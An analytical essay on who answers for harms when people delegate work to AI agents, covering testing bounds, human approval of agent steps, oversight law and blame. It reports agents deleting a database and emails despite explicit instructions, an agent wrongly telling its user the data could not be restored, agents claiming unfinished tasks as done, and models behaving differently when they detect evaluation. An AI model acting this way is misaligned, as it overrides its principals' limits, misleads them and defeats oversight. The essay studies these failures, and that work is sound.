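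*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a stricter standard. People would delegate a task only if someone can verify its result precisely, and would keep splitting a task into smaller ones until that is possible. They would also narrow an agent's permissions to match the task, for instance by letting it read one folder and nothing else.

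How well the standard works depends on what the principal chooses to verify. A manager who checks only that the disk has 100 gigabytes free will approve the nine runs that moved files, and probably also the run that deleted customer records. She also has to check that nothing else changed.

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, goes further than the DeepMind paper and concludes from it that an instruction grants a licence rather than defining a task if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome. That would be bad for most principals, since a licence is compatible with almost any route. But the conclusion is too strong, because someone who asks a friend to book any restaurant that doesn't cook with nuts can't specify the outcome, yet has clearly ruled out the restaurants that do.

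### Limits that did not hold

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building a product with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and, according to SFist (2025), told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted his live database anyway. Huang puts the loss at 1,206 records. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself.

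In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). It deleted more than 200 emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

The likely cause was that a language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. According to Tom's Hardware, Yue's large inbox filled this space, so the software compressed the earlier material, including the instruction she had given in the conversation.

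Neither Lemkin nor Yue intended the deletions, on any view of intention. Their instructions are good evidence of that but did little to prevent the deletions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) observes that a warning in a prompt does not remove any of an agent's capabilities. At best, it makes the forbidden act less likely. After Lemkin's incident, Replit separated development databases from live ones, which protects customers even when an agent ignores their instructions.

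Blocking an agent's access is safer than forbidding it, but forbidding it shows more clearly what the principal wanted. A manager who only blocks access may leave it unclear whether she would have accepted some other route. If she only forbids it, her wishes are plain, but the agent can still act against them.

Baum and colleagues say that the provider must answer for it when a reasonable limit fails because the software didn't preserve or enforce it. That seems right for most users, who can't be expected to know how an agent compresses its memory. Yue blamed herself for a rookie mistake. Someone in her job might well have known about the compression, so a user like her could share the fault for a lost instruction even if the provider would be solely at fault with most users.

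### Meaningful human control

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a general standard for such cases, called meaningful human control. As Baum and colleagues explain it, a system must meet two conditions. *Tracking* requires that the system would act differently if the relevant reasons of the relevant people were different. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in the system's design or operation to understand what it can do and to be suitably placed to bear moral responsibility for it.

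OpenClaw stopped tracking Yue's reasons once it lost her instruction, because it would then have treated her emails the same way whether or not she wanted it to wait. A system can also track some reasons and miss others. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a self-driving car that brakes and merges when it should, but hurries when the driver's plan is to get home safely rather than quickly.

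Sampling complicates tracking, because an agent can behave differently on two runs even when nobody's reasons have changed. We therefore have to compare distributions of behavior across many runs. Suppose that forbidding an agent to use other servers cuts the number of runs in which it uses them from nine in 1,000 to one. The agent then tracks the prohibition fairly well overall, although it doesn't respond to it at all in the one remaining run. As with Shepherd's "sufficient" control, someone has to decide how much tracking is enough.

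The tracing condition is easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. It may be enough that one of the developer's engineers understands the agent, even if the manager knows almost nothing about it. The condition ensures that somebody can be held responsible, but that person may not be the principal.

Meaningful human control is not a test of intention either. Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system under such control must track *good* reasons, not whatever moves its user. On that reading, an agent that deletes customer records whenever a malicious user wants them gone isn't under meaningful human control, even though the user is deleting the records on purpose.

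### Oversight before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues apply these ideas to agents that take too many steps for anyone to watch. Approving every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing overall patterns afterward may come too late. They propose that the principal do most of the work beforehand by writing a "normative agenda", which sets out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter when the rules run out, and when it must hand a decision back. The principal then inspects what happened and revises the agenda.

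Their example is a researcher whose agent manages her correspondence. Each meeting it declines is one she had reason to decline, because the slot was taken or the request came late. But over a week, most of the declined requests come from students, who tend to ask at short notice. She cares a great deal about supervising students but had never written that down. No single decision would have revealed the problem, so she could have approved each one without noticing it.

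The researcher didn't intend to neglect her students, and the first week's neglect may not be her fault. If she reads the log, sees the pattern and leaves the agenda as it is, she has foreseen and accepted the second week's neglect. If she never reads the log, Baum and colleagues count her failure to inspect it as a fault in itself.

Oversight doesn't remove luck, but shifts it from whether the agent happens to act well to whether the principal happens to think of the considerations that turn out to be important. This still makes it easier to judge her fairly, because we can assess how carefully she thought, while a random draw involves no care to assess. But an agenda and a tidy inspection schedule can also give the appearance of control when nobody is exercising it.

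### Three thousand clean runs

Testing tells a principal what risk she is taking, within limits that are easy to calculate. If p is again the risk of a deletion in one run, the chance that n independent test runs are all clean is (1-p)^n. To find the largest risk that a clean series leaves reasonably open, set that chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

(1-p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly -3. After 300 clean runs, the manager can put a 95 percent upper bound of about 1 in 100 on the risk. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, and 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If exactly one run includes a deletion, she needs roughly 4,740 runs instead of 3,000 for the 1 in 1,000 bound.

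The 95 percent means that if the risk were at or above the bound, a clean series of that length would occur at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the risk has a 95 percent chance of being below the bound. A company could exploit the one-in-20 chance by rerunning the series until it got a clean one, much as a user reruns a prompt to get a better draft. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, the company would have an even chance of getting a clean series of 3,000 within 14 attempts. The bound is informative only if the company also reports the failed series.

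More seriously, the 3/n bound covers only conditions like those in the tests. Yue had tried her agent on a small "toy" inbox, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she became overconfident because it had worked there for weeks. But that inbox was too small to fill the model's memory, so it could not have triggered the fault. She had run no tests with the memory full, so for that condition n was zero and the bound was undefined.

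Even tests on a fair sample of real servers can miss something rare. If one server in 2,000 has an odd folder structure that makes the agent delete records every time, 3,000 tests still have a 22 percent chance of missing every such server. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour, so an agent might not treat a test server like a real one.

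On Shepherd's account, which measures control by success rates, testing reveals how much control the manager has but doesn't increase it. Testing does change her ethical and legal position. If the agent completed 3,000 relevant test runs without a deletion and then deletes the records, she can say what risk she took and why she thought it worth taking. If the tests showed three deletions and she launched the agent anyway, she knowingly took that risk and has to show that it was justified.

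The principal may not be the right person to run the tests. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents a run, 3,000 tests cost $1,500. That is too much to spend before a single launch with an expected loss of $200, but it is worthwhile for a developer whose customers will launch the agent 10,000 times.

### Knowledge or only a signature

An approval request, unlike a test, comes after the agent has randomly selected a particular action. When the manager launches the agent, she accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the records. If the agent then stops and shows her a command that would delete the customer folder, she is deciding on one proposal with a known effect. If she understands it and approves, she deletes the records knowingly, no matter how likely the agent was to propose it.

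How far oversight changes what a principal intends and answers for depends largely on whether people read the agent's permission requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. Resilient Cyber reports an earlier figure of 93 percent. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

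Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve them without reading. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

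Anthropic also put the same commands to an automatic classifier, which blocked 937 of them. Its figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic was justifying a decision to replace approval requests with this classifier. The testers also weren't risking their own data and might have been more careful at work, but the gap is very large. If the same rates applied to the disk-space agent, human approval would reduce the risk of deletion from 1 in 1,000 runs to about 1 in 1,160, and the classifier would reduce it to about 1 in 9,100. Adding human approval to the classifier would help very little, since the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed.

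The experiment can't distinguish testers who didn't read the command from those who read it and didn't see the danger. Either way, they didn't know they were approving something destructive. Such an approval shows that the software prompted the person for approval and that the person had the authority to give it, but it doesn't show what they understood.

The manager's signature can still bind her to a purchase, because agreement in contract law depends mainly on outward appearances. In criminal law, approving a command without reading it does not amount to knowing what it would do. It may be reckless if she knew that some requests were dangerous and kept approving requests unread. If she suspected this command was dangerous and avoided checking, wilful blindness may apply.

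With the classifier, by contrast, the manager knows less about each step because nobody asks her to approve it, but the records are safer. Anyone who judges oversight by how often a human approves a step will therefore prefer the arrangement that protects the records less.

People seem to pay more attention when asked to approve something larger. Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of its agent's plans, but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste and not safety, but a plan at least lets the principal see where the work is heading. Huang points out that a record might show 47 approvals in a row and nothing about their result. Experienced users have apparently drawn a similar lesson, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they approve fewer single steps but interrupt the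 agent more often when something looks unusual.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend explicit confirmation before any irreversible step, such as deleting a database, but warn that people will stop reading the requests if there are too many. Harmless steps should therefore go through without confirmation, so that people pay attention to the few requests they get. Making fewer steps irreversible also reduces the harm from a careless approval. If the server keeps deleted files for a week, a manager who carelessly approves a deletion loses an afternoon restoring her customers' records instead of losing the records themselves.

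Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks" for tasks that one agent passes to another. At set points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. Since an AI agent can't own money or appear in court, the first option works only if a company agrees to cover the liability. The second again raises the problem that the human might not read the request.

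### Review, ratification and records

A manager who learns that the agent moved files to another team's server the night before can undo the move, object to it or keep the freed space. Keeping the space, knowing how she got it, resembles what agency law calls ratification. A principal who learns the important facts and accepts an unauthorised act generally takes on its legal consequences, as though she had authorised it beforehand.

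Ratifying on Tuesday what the agent did on Monday can't change what the principal intended, because her later decision can't have guided the agent. But it does make her responsible for leaving the files where they are.

The manager can ratify only what she knows about, and an agent's own report is a poor source. Lemkin's agent was wrong about whether he could recover his data, and Baum and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. She should therefore check the server herself. She needn't do so after every run, but a small sample may miss a rare outcome. If nine runs in 1,000 move files, checking 100 runs at random gives her only a 60 percent chance of finding one that did, and she would have to check about 330 to reach 95 percent.

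Records matter most when two people have done the same thing for different reasons. The manager's files may contain test results, a request to block the customer folder and a note on why she thought the remaining risk was acceptable, while the ill-wisher's files show only repeated launches. A note written before the run also helps protect an unlucky manager from hindsight bias.

A record of an approval has to include what was on the approver's screen to show what she knew. "Approved at 14:02" doesn't show whether she saw the full command or a favourable summary of it. The record should also show whether her answer had any effect, because some review systems record a rejection without blocking the action, as Jarmak notes. Many companies are far from keeping such records. Huang reports that only 28 percent of organisations can reliably connect an agent's actions to a responsible human.

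### Article 14

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. An agent that tidies a company's disk would probably not qualify. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The location of that button matters too, since Yue had to run to her computer to stop her agent.

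These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products, such as safety components.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be enabled to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness is a weak remedy if overseers rely on the machine because they have already reviewed fifty requests that afternoon. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on providers and so doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. Article 14 sets no minimum for what share of dangerous actions an overseer should catch, so a company could perhaps formally comply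 with a reviewer who catches one in 20.

Huang objects that the requirement for oversight to be effective and suited to the system's autonomy doesn't specify whether people should oversee single operations or final outcomes. Baum and colleagues think their anticipatory oversight is compatible with the requirement, and add that people should postpone using an agent if nobody can make it overseeable in this way.

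### Overseers who absorb the blame

Critics of human oversight use the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little real control over a system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Uber's safety driver, who pleaded guilty while the company faced no charge, is a likely example.

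Anthropic's experiment makes the worry more pressing. After 50 requests, about 19 in 20 testers approved a dangerous command. If an employee does the same at work, the mistake reflects very little on the employee, because almost anyone in that role would have made it, and much more on whoever decided that an employee's approval was an adequate safeguard.

Defenders of oversight can reply that the objection applies only to people who oversee the agent in name. An overseer who has time to read, can understand what they see, and has the authority and means to stop the agent isn't a crumple zone, and can fairly take some of the blame if they don't bother to look. When those conditions are missing, the blame should move to the people who designed the arrangement. Tomašev and colleagues, who cite Elish, accept that nobody should put a human into a chain of delegation merely to absorb liability.

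The reply is sound, but companies have an incentive to ignore it. At a technology conference in March 2026, the researcher Kate Crawford complained of "accountability laundering", in which companies blame the algorithm (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). A company that appoints a nominal overseer can blame that person instead.

A version of the same objection applies to the view that principals must answer even for harms that weren't their fault. Baum and colleagues distinguish answering for a harm from being blamed for it, but at work the person who has to explain a disaster is often the person who gets blamed. Their view is fair to principals only where an employer will accept "I took these precautions, and this was the one run in a thousand" as a complete answer.

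### Reasons not to look

Testing an agent can make a company more culpable by giving it knowledge of the agent's flaws. Suppose two developers sell the same flawed agent. One tests it, finds that it deletes records in one run in 100, and sells it anyway, while the other never tests it. In a lawsuit, the first developer's test results would show that it knew about the flaw, while the second could say that it didn't know, so a lawyer concerned only with limiting liability might advise against testing.

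Developers disclose little about what their safety tests find. Huang cites an index of 30 leading agents. The developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety evaluations, and 23 had no outside testing. Some of the 25 may have been tested thoroughly without the results being published, which is what one would expect if published results can be used against a company.

Avoiding tests is bad advice for a developer. A developer that could easily have found the flaw is negligent for not looking, and one that avoided a test because it suspected the result may be wilfully blind. Testing can also clear a developer. If 3,000 relevant runs show no flaw, it has evidence of care that a developer that did not test lacks. The tester in the example is at fault because it decided to sell after seeing the result. If it had fixed the flaw, the record of that test would be its best defence.

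A developer can benefit legally from not testing when it suspects no particular flaw but knows that any flaw it finds will be very expensive to fix. If it tests and finds one, it must pay for the repair or sell the product knowing about the flaw. If it doesn't test, it risks only a finding of negligence, and some of its customers can't sue for negligence because their losses are purely financial. Compulsory testing would remove this advantage, but the rule would have to specify the test conditions as well as the number of runs, or developers would test on unrealistically simple inboxes.
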